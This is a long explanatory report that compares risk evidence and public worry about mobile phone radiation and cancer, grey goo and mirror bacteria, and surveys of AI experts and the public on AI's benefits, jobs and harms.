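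In the Million Women Study, researchers asked about phone use before anyone fell ill, so a diagnosis could not affect the answers. The women developed 3,268 brain tumours, and glioma was slightly less common among phone users (relative risk 0.89). But few of the women were heavy users, and only 18 percent of those with phones talked for half an hour or more a week. *Interpretation of Epidemiological Studies on the Relationship Between Mobile Phone Use* raises another objection, that phones might make existing tumours grow faster without causing new ones. In its model, ten years of phone use bring a tumour forward by about three years, yet a study like the Million Women Study would still find a relative risk of 0.98. The model shows that the study could have missed this kind of harm, but it provides no evidence that the harm exists.

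COSMOS has the best measurements of phone use, because its researchers corrected participants' own estimates with records from network operators. In their first results on brain tumours, published in 2024, they found no increase with call time or years of use. But they had only 149 gliomas, so the confidence interval for the heaviest callers is wide enough to include Interphone's estimate of 1.4.

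### Brain-tumour rates and the review for the World Health Organization

Cancer registers can be used to check whether phones cause brain tumours without relying on people's memory of their phone use. If phones raised the risk of glioma by 50 percent after ten years, and nine in ten adults used them, the national rate would eventually rise by about 45 percent. *Trends in Malignant and Benign Brain Tumor Incidence and Mobile Phone Use* found no such rise in the United States between 2000 and 2021, although the country had 361 million phone subscriptions by 2021. Rates of most brain cancers were stable, even in the temporal lobe, which is close to the ear and among the parts of the brain that absorb the most radiation. Meningioma rates rose slightly, probably because doctors were doing more brain scans and finding tumours that caused no symptoms.

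Registers are less useful for ruling out a risk limited to heavy users. If only the top tenth of users had a 40 percent higher risk, the national rate would rise by 4 percent, which could easily go unnoticed. But in 2010 Elisabeth Cardis, who led Interphone, described its participants as light users by the standards of that time. As more people reached the call times of Interphone's heaviest group, a risk at that level should have become easier to detect.

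The World Health Organization (WHO) commissioned Karipidis and colleagues to review all of this evidence. They examined 63 articles from 1994 to 2022, with participants from 22 countries. The pooled relative risk of glioma for phone users was 1.01 (confidence interval 0.89 to 1.13), and the risk did not increase with years of use, hours of calls or number of calls. They also used simulations of national tumour rates, which showed that a relative risk above 1.5 after ten or more years of use was implausible. Some of the reviewed studies had reported risks that high, and leaving out five of them reduced the estimate for long-term users to 0.95.

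About six people in 100,000 develop a glioma each year, so even a 13 percent increase, the top of the interval, would add less than one case per 100,000 people a year. Karipidis and colleagues had "moderate" confidence that phones do not cause brain tumours. There is less evidence on phone masts. They had moderate confidence that masts do not cause leukaemia in children and low confidence that they do not cause brain tumours in children, and they found no suitable studies of the same tumours in adults. They did not expect to find any studies of 5G phones because the phones were too new.

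Critics do not accept the review as a guarantee of safety. *The WHO-commissioned systematic reviews on health effects of radiofrequency radiation* argues that the WHO's reviewers left out relevant studies and pooled results that differed too much. These criticisms are reasons to be less confident in the exact figure of 1.01, but they do not explain why national tumour rates have stayed flat.

### Rats exposed for two years

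The strongest evidence of harm comes from rats. In 2018 the US National Toxicology Program (NTP), a government programme that tests chemicals and other agents, published a study that cost more than $30 million. Its scientists exposed rats to phone signals for two years, starting before birth, for about nine hours a day in ten-minute bursts. The animals absorbed 1.5, 3 or 6 W/kg across the whole body. At the highest dose of one type of signal, 6 of 90 male rats developed a malignant schwannoma of the heart, a tumour of the cells that insulate nerves, compared with none of the 90 unexposed males.

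According to *Evaluation of the genotoxicity of cell phone radiofrequency radiation*, the NTP called this "clear evidence" that the radiation caused cancer in male rats. It also attributed some brain gliomas in males to the radiation, but judged the results for female rats and for mice equivocal. Of about 600 agents that the NTP had tested by 2019, only 12 had increased brain tumours in rats. The Ramazzini Institute in Italy also found heart schwannomas in male rats, at much lower doses.

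The result depends heavily on the absence of tumours in the unexposed rats. If six tumours fell at random among 180 animals, all six would land in the exposed group about 1.4 percent of the time. But *Controversy in Electromagnetic Safety* gives a historical rate of 1.3 percent for this tumour in unexposed males, or about one rat in 90. With one tumour among the controls, the chance of a split at least as uneven rises to about 6 percent, just above the conventional limit for statistical significance. One of the study's reviewers made a similar point, according to *Are Exposures to Multiple Frequencies the Key to Future Radiofrequency Research?*. This simple comparison leaves out the rise in tumours with dose, which the NTP also took into account.

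The exposed rats also lived longer. 28 percent of the unexposed males survived to the end of the study, compared with 50 to 68 percent of the exposed ones. These tumours usually appear late in life, so the exposed rats had more time to develop them. Nobody has a settled explanation for the difference in survival.

### The dispute over the animal evidence

The WHO also commissioned a review of the animal studies from a team led by Meike Mevissen of the University of Bern. *Effects of radiofrequency electromagnetic field exposure on cancer in laboratory animal studies* (Mevissen et al., 2025) covered 52 studies, 20 of which had exposed animals for most of their lives. The team found little or no sign that the radiation caused cancer in most organs, but expressed "high" certainty that it increased gliomas and heart schwannomas in male rats, based on two positive studies for each tumour. They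 did not pool the results because they thought the studies differed too much.

Four scientists at Germany's radiation protection office pooled the animal studies. ARPANSA's *Commentary on the systematic review of radiofrequency field exposure and animal cancer* (2026) summarises the result. The odds ratio was 3.3 for glioma (confidence interval 0.46 to 23.84) and 9.11 for heart schwannoma (1.51 to 54.84). Because the intervals were so wide, the German scientists lowered the certainty of the evidence from high to low. Mevissen's team replied that one cannot combine different strains of rat, and that for rare cancers a positive study should outweigh a negative one. They conceded many smaller errors and published a corrected version of their review in July 2026, with the same conclusions.

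The German analysis weakens the case for glioma, since an odds ratio of 1 is well within the interval. It weakens the case for heart schwannoma less, because even the lower end of that interval is above 1. "Low certainty" here means that the size of the effect is very uncertain, but the critics' own calculation still supports an effect. But Mevissen's rule about rare cancers is hard to defend, because if a positive result always outweighs a negative one, chance alone will eventually make almost anything look carcinogenic.

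Both sides in this dispute have commitments. Karipidis works for ARPANSA and is vice chair of ICNIRP, the commission that writes the international exposure guidelines. According to Microwave News' *Systematic Review Pointing to Cancer Risk Downloaded Some 28,000 Times in 2025* (2026), the German office is ICNIRP's main sponsor, and two of Mevissen's defenders belong to a group that scientists founded to oppose ICNIRP. Mevissen has also accused the WHO of trying to make her team tone down its findings.

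Researchers in Japan and South Korea repeated part of the NTP study. Each team exposed about 70 male rats of the same strain to radiation at 4 W/kg for two years, and compared them with 70 rats in identical chambers with the signal off and 70 in ordinary cages. Both teams published in January 2026, and neither found a significant increase in any tumour or any damage to DNA. Imaida, Kawabe and colleagues (2026), in *The International Collaborative Animal Study of mobile phone radiofrequency radiation carcinogenicity*, report one heart schwannoma in each of the three Japanese groups. They found two gliomas among the caged rats, one among the exposed rats and none among the rats in chambers with the signal off.

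ARPANSA treats the two studies as strong evidence against the NTP's result, but each is too small for that. Based on the NTP's figures for the same type of signal, 4 W/kg should cause about three heart schwannomas in a group of this size. The Japanese team would have needed about seven, against one in the comparison group, for a significant result, so they would probably have found nothing significant even if the NTP was right. The actual count is more informative than the significance test, but if three were expected, the chance of seeing one or none would still be about 1 in 5. Imaida and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out small changes in rare tumours.

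The exposed rats in the Japanese study again lived longer, with 65 percent surviving to the end compared with 43 percent of the rats in silent chambers, but they did not develop more of these tumours, which strengthens the result. The original plan was to combine the data from the two countries, which would make the test more sensitive, but neither paper explains what happened to that plan. Microwave News reports that the Japanese team dropped a planned group at 6 W/kg, the dose at which the NTP saw the most heart tumours.

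### Why rats and people can give different answers

Dose explains part of the difference. The NTP exposed rats to as much as 6 W/kg over the whole body, 75 times the public limit of 0.08 W/kg. The gap is narrower for phones, because American rules allow up to 1.6 W/kg in the gram of tissue that absorbs the most. But a phone mainly exposes tissue near the ear, while the experiment exposed the rats' whole bodies for nine hours a day. Critics of the NTP think the highest dose raised the rats' core temperature by more than 1°C. If so, heat may have contributed to the tumours, and the experiment would provide little evidence about exposures too weak to warm the body.

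Rat gliomas also lack some of the molecular features of human ones, and heart schwannomas are extremely rare in people. But acoustic neuroma, a benign tumour on the nerve from the ear to the brain, grows from the same type of cell as heart schwannoma. Hardell and others therefore see the rat tumours as support for their findings in people. Karipidis and colleagues found no increase in acoustic neuroma among phone users, with a relative risk of 1.03.

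High-dose animal experiments test whether radio waves can cause cancer, while studies of phone users measure the risk at everyday doses. Radio waves could therefore cause tumours in heavily exposed male rats while phones cause no detectable cancer in people. The reassuring evidence on people is the better guide to whether phones are safe to use, but it is still unsettled whether radio waves can cause cancer at all.

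### What "possibly carcinogenic" means

The best-known official statement about phones and cancer is a hazard classification by the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the WHO agency that also assessed glyphosate. In May 2011, IARC brought together 30 scientists from 14 countries, who put radio-frequency radiation in Group 2B, "possibly carcinogenic to humans". *International and National Expert Group Evaluations* reports that they judged the animal evidence "limited" and the evidence for a biological mechanism "weak". They also considered the evidence from people limited, and relied mainly on Interphone's heaviest users and Hardell's studies.

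IARC groups agents by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer, not by the size of the risk. Group 1 agents definitely cause cancer in people, Group 2A agents probably do, Group 2B agents possibly do, and Group 3 agents are those IARC cannot classify. Tobacco smoke and processed meat are both in Group 1, although smoking kills far more people. An agent in Group 2B could turn out to be harmless, slightly harmful or very harmful.

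IARC's advisers have made a new evaluation of radio waves a high priority for 2025 to 2029. Under IARC's rules, limited evidence in people and "sufficient" evidence in animals normally lead to Group 2A, "probably carcinogenic". A panel that accepted Mevissen's conclusions and left the human evidence as it was could move phones up to that group, even though human studies since 2011 have been mostly reassuring. If the panel instead judged the human evidence inadequate and the animal evidence still limited, phones could drop to Group 3.

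The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has become more worried about phone radiation than some of its own scientists. In January 2026 it announced a new study of the radiation, and the Food and Drug Administration removed web pages that had described phones as safe. HHS said the pages contained "old conclusions", according to Scientific American's *RFK, Jr., shifts focus to questioning whether cell phones are safe*. Fox News reported that health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. called electromagnetic radiation "a major health concern". HealthDay's *HHS announces new study of cellphone radiation and health* (2026) noted that the National Cancer Institute, part of HHS, still advised that phones do not appear to cause cancer. On 17 September 2026 HHS asked experts and the public for evidence on the health effects of electromagnetic fields (HHS, 2026). None of these steps followed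 a new finding of harm in people.

### How worried phone users were

In a European Union survey in 2010, nearly half of respondents said they were concerned about the health risks of electromagnetic fields. About seven in ten thought phone masts affected people's health at least to some extent, and about two-thirds thought the same of phones. In Britain in the spring of 2020, arsonists set fire to dozens of masts after a rumour linked 5G to Covid-19.

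Yet phone sales kept growing. Swerdlow, Feychting and colleagues (2011), in *Mobile Phones, Brain Tumors, and the Interphone Study*, noted public concern about cancer when the world had more than 4.6 billion phone subscriptions. By 2022 it had 8.6 billion, or 108 for every 100 people. Most of the people who were worried must have owned phones. If 90 percent of adults have a phone and 46 percent are worried, then at least 36 percent are worried and have a phone, even if everyone without one is worried.

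People can sincerely worry about phone radiation and still buy a phone. They may think the risk is small and worth taking, as many drivers do with cars, and they can limit it by using a headset or sending texts. The finding does show that "concerned" can mean anything from a passing doubt to a fear strong enough to change behavior. The same caution applies to surveys in which people who use AI say they are worried about it.

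People seemed slightly more worried about masts than phones, as one would expect, since they don't choose to be exposed to masts. But a phone held to the ear usually exposes the head to far more radiation than a nearby mast does. Opposition to masts can even increase exposure, because a phone far from a mast has to transmit at higher power.

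## Grey goo: a fear examined by physical theory

Nobody has built a self-replicating nanomachine, so the case for and against worrying about grey goo rests on calculation.

The scenario comes from Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986). Drexler imagined "assemblers", machines smaller than a living cell that would build objects by putting molecules in exact positions. A machine that could build almost anything could also build a copy of itself. Much of the book describes hoped-for benefits, such as cheap goods and cures for most diseases, but Drexler also warns that tough artificial "bacteria" able to eat anything could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) trace the concern back to an earlier source, a 1972 lecture by the physicist Freeman Dyson.

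### Thirty-six doublings

Drexler estimated that a self-copying assembler would need fewer than 150 million atoms, and assumed a billion to be safe. If its arm placed a million atoms a second, one copy would take:

1,000,000,000 atoms ÷ 1,000,000 atoms per second = 1,000 seconds

That is about 17 minutes, roughly the time a bacterium takes to divide in good conditions. Ten hours contain 36 such periods. A machine working alone would make 36 copies in that time, but if every copy also makes copies, the total doubles every 1,000 seconds:

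2^36 ≈ 69 billion machines

Together, these replicators would weigh only about a milligram. After about 66 doublings, or 18 hours, they would weigh a ton, and in less than two days they would outweigh the Earth.

The arithmetic is right, but it applies equally to bacteria. The descendants of one gut bacterium, dividing every 20 minutes, would also outweigh the Earth within two days. This never happens because bacteria run out of food, and Drexler added that his replicators' bottle of chemicals would run dry long before they reached that mass. The doubling time shows how fast replicators could grow with unlimited supplies, so the danger depends on what would stop them.

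### Materials, distance and heat

Robert Freitas (2000) made the first detailed attempt to work out those limits, in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*. "Ecophagy" is his word for the eating of the living world. Freitas worked at Zyvex, a Texas company that hoped to build assemblers, so he had an interest in the technology's future. Ignoring waste heat and the time needed to spread, he found that a replicator that copied itself every 100 seconds could convert all life on Earth into copies of itself in about two hours.

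A shortage of raw materials would slow the goo down. The machines in Drexler's designs consist largely of diamond-like carbon. Living things are about 23 percent carbon by weight, while rock contains very little carbon and almost no usable energy, so the goo would consume plants and animals rather than the ground. Some of the designs are also up to 8 percent sulphur, compared with 0.2 percent for the human body. Collecting enough sulphur could make copying 41 times slower, increasing Drexler's copying time from 1,000 seconds to more than 11 hours, though a better design might need less sulphur.

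Replicators that accidentally escaped from one laboratory and drifted on the wind at 10 metres per second would take nearly a month to cover the Earth. If an attacker released them at a million evenly spaced sites, they would cover it in 40 minutes.

The tightest limit is heat. Drexler had estimated that building a kilogram of such machinery by straightforward methods would release about 100 megajoules. Freitas multiplied this by the mass of all living things, about 5 × 10^15 kilograms. The Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more as it warms. If it were 4°C warmer, it would radiate about 10^16 extra watts. The time needed to get rid of the heat is therefore:

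(5 × 10^15 kg × 10^8 joules per kg) ÷ 10^16 watts = 5 × 10^7 seconds, or roughly 20 months

Replicators that worked faster would heat the planet more and be easier to notice. If they heated it to the boiling point of water, they would start to destroy their own food supply. But the result depends heavily on how efficient the machines are. The table shows how long the last doubling would take, starting when the machines have already converted half of all living matter.

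| Heat released per kilogram built | Time for the last doubling, with 4°C of warming | Time for the last doubling, with the Earth's surface at 100°C |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megajoules | 19 months | 12 days |
| 10 megajoules | 2 months | 28 hours |
| 1 megajoule | 6 days | 3 hours |
| 0.1 megajoules | 14 hours | 17 minutes |

Drexler thought the lowest figure might be possible in theory, but Freitas knew of no design that came close to it. Living things, after billions of years of evolution, use about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix.

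Even at 100 megajoules, the limit of 20 months is less reassuring than it seems. The 100 megajoules are per kilogram of finished machine, but Freitas applied them to the whole mass of living things, less than a quarter of which could become machines. Correcting for this reduces the limit to between four and five months. Converting just 1 percent of living matter would also be a disaster if that 1 percent was mostly crops, because it would cause a famine. It would release a hundredth of the heat, which by Freitas's figures the Earth could radiate away in about six days at the same 4°C of warming.

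Freitas thought that a replicator able to digest every kind of living thing was too complicated to arise by accident. He did not rule out a deliberate release, but thought constant monitoring could catch one early enough to stop it. In their later book, Freitas and Merkle add that the defences would take significant effort to develop and deploy.

### How the alarm spread

The fear reached a wide audience through another technologist, Bill Joy, the co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. In the *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that nanotechnology, genetic engineering and intelligent robots shared a danger that earlier weapons lacked, because they could produce things that copy themselves and multiply out of control. He also thought small groups could misuse these technologies with knowledge alone, whereas nuclear weapons had required rare materials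 and large facilities.

Joy had read and enjoyed Drexler's book in the 1980s. Physicists then persuaded him that nanotechnology might never work, and he stopped worrying. He changed his mind in 1999, when a physicist friend told him that electronics made from single molecules had become practical. He now thought the breakthrough that would make assemblers possible was "quite likely within the next 20 years", but that period ended in 2020 without an assembler. He rejected Drexler's proposed defence, a protective shield of nanomachines, because the shield might itself attack the living world. He proposed giving up the most dangerous lines of research instead.

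In Britain the story became associated with the Prince of Wales, now King Charles III. In the spring of 2003, Times Higher Education's *IoP invites prince to meet 'grey-goo' experts* (2003) reported that he had asked to meet scientists about nanotechnology's "enormous environmental and social risks". Time magazine said he feared the planet might turn into lifeless goo, and traced his interest to ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organisation that wanted a worldwide moratorium on nanotechnology research until tests had shown it was safe. But much of ETC Group's evidence concerned the possible toxicity of nanoparticles, the tiny grains that manufacturers were already putting in sunscreen.

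The prince became famous in this debate for fearing grey goo, but he denied having that fear. In *An article by HRH The Prince of Wales on nanotechnology*, published in 2004, he wrote that he had never used the expression "grey goo" and that such beliefs belonged in science fiction. He worried about more ordinary matters, such as who would bear the risks and who would own the patents. He also complained that the European Union spent only about 5 percent of its nanotechnology research money on environmental, social and ethical questions.

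### Could anyone build an assembler?

Most scientists who dismissed grey goo did so because they doubted that assemblers could exist. The best-known sceptic was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Baum (2003) published four letters between Smalley and Eric Drexler in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*.

Smalley had argued that an assembler would need several "fingers" to control the atoms in a reaction. The fingers would be too fat to fit into the small space where the reaction happens, and too sticky to let go of the atoms they held. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. He said that enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines inside cells, work without them, and that his assemblers would likewise bring whole molecules together in the right position and let them react.

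Smalley then asked where the enzymes would come from. Known enzymes work in water, so a machine that relied on them could not make steel, silicon or anything else that water-based chemistry cannot produce. Drexler answered that his machines would use no enzymes. They would work dry, he said, and precise positioning would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together will cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one, and he expected the list of reactions that worked reliably to be very short.

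Neither man could prove his case. Drexler relied on calculations about a factory that nobody had built, and Smalley on a chemist's experience of how molecules behave. Smalley was ruling out only dry, diamond-like replicators, since bacteria show that molecular machines can copy themselves in water. He thought a water-based replicator would have many weaknesses, but he did not call it impossible. Both men were also concerned about public opinion. Smalley thought talk of nanotechnology's dangers threatened support for research, and Drexler accused him of calming the public with false claims of impossibility.

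Drexler offered another answer in June 2004, when he and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, which argued that useful manufacturing did not need free-living replicators. Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) presented the paper as a scientific answer to an overactive fear. A nanofactory could sit on a desk and turn purified chemicals into products, including parts for another factory. Like a printer, it could not escape and consume a forest. To live in the wild, a replicator would also need to move about, find food and digest it, and a manufacturer would have no reason to add these abilities.

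This is a good argument against an accident but a weaker one against sabotage, because someone who wanted a weapon might add those abilities on purpose. According to *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), the paper accepted that the laws of physics allow runaway replicators. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler called the scenario an obsolete distraction but still thought advanced nanotechnology raised serious concerns.

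In a joint report for the British government in July 2004, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering found no evidence that anyone would develop self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future. They were more concerned about nanoparticles, and advised factories and laboratories to treat them as hazardous and avoid releasing them until researchers knew more.

### Who was afraid?

There is little evidence that the public dreaded grey goo. The Prince of Wales cited a survey done for the Royal Society in which only 29 percent of British people recognised the word "nanotechnology", and those who did were generally positive about it.

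The best comparison of the two groups comes from the United States. In *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public*, Scheufele, Corley and colleagues (2007) asked the same questions of 1,015 adults by telephone and 363 leading nanotechnology researchers by post. The researchers came from a list of about 1,000 of the most-cited Americans in the field. Of seven possible drawbacks, the public worried more about loss of privacy, terrorism, an arms race, job losses and self-replicating robots, while the scientists worried more about pollution and new health problems.

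| Possible drawback | Public concerned | Scientists concerned |
|---|---|---|
| New health problems | 20% | over 30% |
| More pollution | 15% | 20% |
| Self-replicating robots | about 10% | about 5% |

The first two rows come from University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Nanotech's health, environment impacts worry scientists*, and the third from *Public and Researchers Hold Different Views of Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* (2009), a summary by the US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative. People who choose a career in nanotechnology are probably more at ease with it than most, so their greater concern about health is notable. Scheufele explained that the scientists were saying nobody had done the research, not reporting known harms. *Risks and nanotechnology* (Siegrist, Wiek and colleagues, 2007), a smaller Swiss study, found the public more concerned than the experts, but it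 included only 46 experts, who were not a random sample.

The public was about twice as likely as scientists to worry about self-replicating robots, but nine in ten members of the public were not worried, and both groups rated this the lowest of the risks. Grey goo was mainly a fear among technologists, campaigners and newspaper editors. Unlike nuclear power and GM food, it did not cause mass public alarm, and including it in a list of false alarms makes the public look more easily frightened than it was.

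### Mirror bacteria

Biologists have since warned about a different self-copying hazard, mirror bacteria. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right glove. All known life uses left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, but chemists have made mirror proteins and short pieces of mirror DNA, and some biologists were hoping to build a whole mirror cell.

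In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, warned in the journal *Science* against building mirror bacteria and published a technical report of about 300 pages. Immune systems recognise and destroy microbes with molecules that fit particular shapes, and many of these would not fit a mirror bacterium. The viruses that infect bacteria could not attack it, and the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it. It could still grow on simple nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form. The scientists feared lethal infections in people, animals and plants over much of the world. They thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, and urged researchers not to build one unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe.

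Some of the authors had been working towards mirror life, and one of them, Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, gave up her project. Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss which work to restrict, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on making mirror organisms. But the biochemist Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules in China, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that a mirror organism is far beyond present abilities and that broad limits could hold back useful research. Mirror molecules might make good drugs, for example, because the body breaks them down slowly.

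The public heard the warning about mirror bacteria from specialists, several of whom had a professional interest in continuing the research. Mirror bacteria therefore seem to be a hazard that, like climate change, worries experts more than the public, although confirming this would require a survey comparing the two groups. Smalley's objection to assemblers doesn't apply to mirror bacteria, because they would use the same water-based chemistry as ordinary life.

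### What theory can settle without a machine

Physical theory is most useful when a limit applies to every possible design. Any replicator has to release some heat, and a planet at a given temperature can radiate only so much, so Freitas could set a limit without knowing the machine's design. But he had to assume a value for the heat released per kilogram, and the plausible and ideal values differ by a factor of a thousand. Theory alone has not shown which value a real machine would achieve, or whether anyone could build one.

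The absence of a disaster since 1986 is also weak evidence that grey goo is not a danger, because no self-replicating nanomachine has ever existed. Reactors, by contrast, have run long enough for the feared accidents to happen, and some did. The sceptics have been right so far about timing, since the breakthrough Joy expected by 2020 did not arrive, but nobody has tested whether such a machine would be safe.

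Researchers can learn more about mirror bacteria by testing their parts, without making a whole bacterium. Experiments have already shown that mirror proteins resist digestion and tend to provoke weak antibody responses, as the scientists warning against mirror bacteria assume. But those scientists can only predict how a whole mirror organism would fare in a body or a field, because a direct test would require creating one, which they want nobody to do.

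## Attitude surveys of AI experts and the public

Several research groups have asked experts and the public the same questions about AI, and they usually find the public more negative. Experts and the public disagree most about AI's benefits and its effect on jobs. They disagree much less about regulation and several of AI's harms, and some harms worry experts more.

### Benefits and jobs

The best-known comparison is Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published in April 2025. In August 2024 Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults from a randomly recruited panel. Between August and October it surveyed 1,013 AI experts living in the United States, drawn from authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences. In the table, "highly concerned" means extremely or very concerned.

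| Opinion | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 24% | 76% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 23% | 73% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 64% | 39% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 56% | 25% |
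| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 55% | 57% |
| Worry more about too little regulation than too much | about 60% | 56% |
| Little or no confidence that companies will use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |

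The 52-point gap over personal benefit is about as wide as the one Pew found between scientists and the public over the safety of GM food, but it concerns usefulness rather than danger. A third of the public also said they were unsure whether AI would help or harm them.

Experts were at least as pessimistic as the public about some jobs. About three-quarters of both groups expected AI to reduce the number of cashiers, and 62 percent of experts expected fewer truck drivers, compared with 33 percent of the public. Public worry about employment has since grown. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that in June 2026, 71 percent of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs. Pew has published no newer figure for experts, so the gap may have widened or narrowed.

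In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London found a similar difference over benefits. In June and July 2024, they collected answers from 4,260 people in 92 countries who had recently written papers on AI, using some questions from a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics. Among the researchers, 87 percent thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57 percent of the public. Fewer than 1 percent of the researchers thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36 percent of the public.

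### Harms that worry both groups

When O'Donovan and colleagues asked about negative effects, AI researchers and the British public chose the same top three from a list: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was reduced social contact. The survey covered researchers worldwide but only the British public, though researchers based in Britain gave much the same answers as the rest.

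The London team also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories. The most common was malicious use (10.6 percent), followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and jobs (7.1). Only 3.4 percent of the answers were about existential risk, meaning human extinction or another irreversible disaster. O'Donovan's team concludes that most researchers regard AI as a fairly normal technology whose main dangers come from how people use it.

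The 3 percent figure for existential risk depends partly on how the team divided the answers. Separate categories covered keeping AI aligned with human values and under control (4.0 percent), advanced AI (2.0), unspecified safety fears (1.6) and the loss of human agency (1.0). These and existential risk total at most 12 percent, since one answer could fall into several categories. The categories about how people use AI total nearly 25 percent, so misuse remains the larger worry.

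The question was about researchers' main worry, so someone who sees a 1 in 20 chance of catastrophe might still name misinformation, because it is already happening. About half the researchers thought that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people in every area, was inevitable. Of these, 5 percent gave extinction or control as their main worry, compared with 1 percent of those who did not think it inevitable.

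*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) found that members of the German public rated AI as riskier and less useful than academic experts did. The study used 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, such as "AI drives cars independently". Each of the 119 experts and 1,100 members of the public rated a random 15 of these for likelihood, personal risk, usefulness and overall value. On a scale from −100 to +100, the average risk rating was 35 among the public and 19 among experts, while the average usefulness rating was −5 among the public and 15 among experts.

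The gap between the public's and experts' risk ratings varied widely by use. The public saw far more risk than experts did in using AI to fly aircraft (37 for the public against −13 for experts) and choose medical treatments (46 against 13). Experts saw more risk in AI favouring certain groups of people (38 against 62), writing news on its own (50 against 70) and watching people's behaviour in public (46 against 62). By these ratings, AI pilots resemble the technologies that the public dreaded more than experts did, while biased AI resembles climate change, which worries experts more.

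Surveys differ on whether experts or the public want stricter copyright rules for AI training. In 2025, Loakman and Lin (2026, *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*) asked 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public whether companies should be free to train AI on publicly available data without the copyright holders' consent. Only 4 percent of the public agreed, compared with 31 percent of practitioners. The participants were volunteers recruited through university mailing lists, Reddit and a survey-exchange site, so these percentages are a weak guide to either population. In the London survey, researchers seemed stricter than the public. Explicit permission was favored by 47 percent of researchers in universities and 43 percent of those in industry, compared with 37 percent of the British public in a separate poll, though a quarter of the public respondents answered "don't know".

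### Scientists who see both high risk and high benefit

Someone can expect great benefits from AI and also think it very dangerous. Averages hide such people, so Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard looked for them with a statistical method that groups people by their pattern of answers. Bao had already used a similar method on 2,700 Americans with several other colleagues in *Whose AI?*. For the later study, the three researchers surveyed 2,352 AI scientists in early 2022, some months before ChatGPT appeared, and compared them with the public. O’Donovan and colleagues give the results:

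| Group | Sees high benefit | Sees high risk | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | yes | no | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Ambivalent | yes | yes | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Sceptical | no | yes | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | no | no | 0.2% | 3.1% |
| Ambiguous | unclear | unclear | 28.8% | 45.9% |

Half of the scientists and 47 percent of the public clearly saw high risk, counting the ambivalent and sceptical groups together. Sixty-two percent of the scientists clearly saw high benefit, compared with 26 percent of the public. On these figures, the two populations differed greatly over AI's benefits but hardly at all over its risks. The comparison leaves out the ambiguous group, which was nearly half of the public, and does not show which dangers people had in mind.

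The large ambivalent group also makes answers to Pew's question about excitement and concern harder to interpret. An ambivalent scientist who feels slightly more excited than concerned counts as excited, even if that concern is serious.

### Who counts as an expert

None of these studies could draw a random sample of AI experts, because nobody has a complete list of them. Pew relied on conference speakers and authors. O'Donovan's team emailed 99,516 paper authors, and 7.6 percent responded. Bao's response rate was 8 percent. People with strong views about AI's effects on society may have been more likely to reply.

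Brauner and colleagues approached about 450 researchers, starting with their own academic contacts. They accepted anyone with more than a year's experience and at least basic knowledge of AI. Of the 119 they kept, 11 claimed only basic knowledge and 51 called themselves "well-informed". Most lived in Germany. The experts answered in English and the public in German, so small differences in wording could have affected the results.

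Men outnumber women in all the expert samples, which matters because male experts are much more optimistic. In Pew's survey, 63 percent of male experts and 36 percent of female experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. The overall figure of 56 percent implies that about a quarter of the experts were women. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 50 percent.

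The gap remains when experts are compared with members of the public of the same sex. Among the public, 22 percent of men and 12 percent of women expected a positive effect. Male experts were 41 points more optimistic than other men, and female experts were 24 points more optimistic than other women. Rowe and Wright objected that experts and lay people in older studies differed in more than expertise. Such differences explain some of the gap here, but not most of it. Sjöberg's caution that people choose their professions also applies.

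Experts' views also differed by employer. Sixty percent of Pew's university experts had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those who worked for companies. In the London survey, researchers in firms were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and more likely to name jobs as their main worry (9 percent against 7). More than three-quarters of that sample worked in universities or research organisations, so it is weak evidence of views at the companies that build the most powerful systems.

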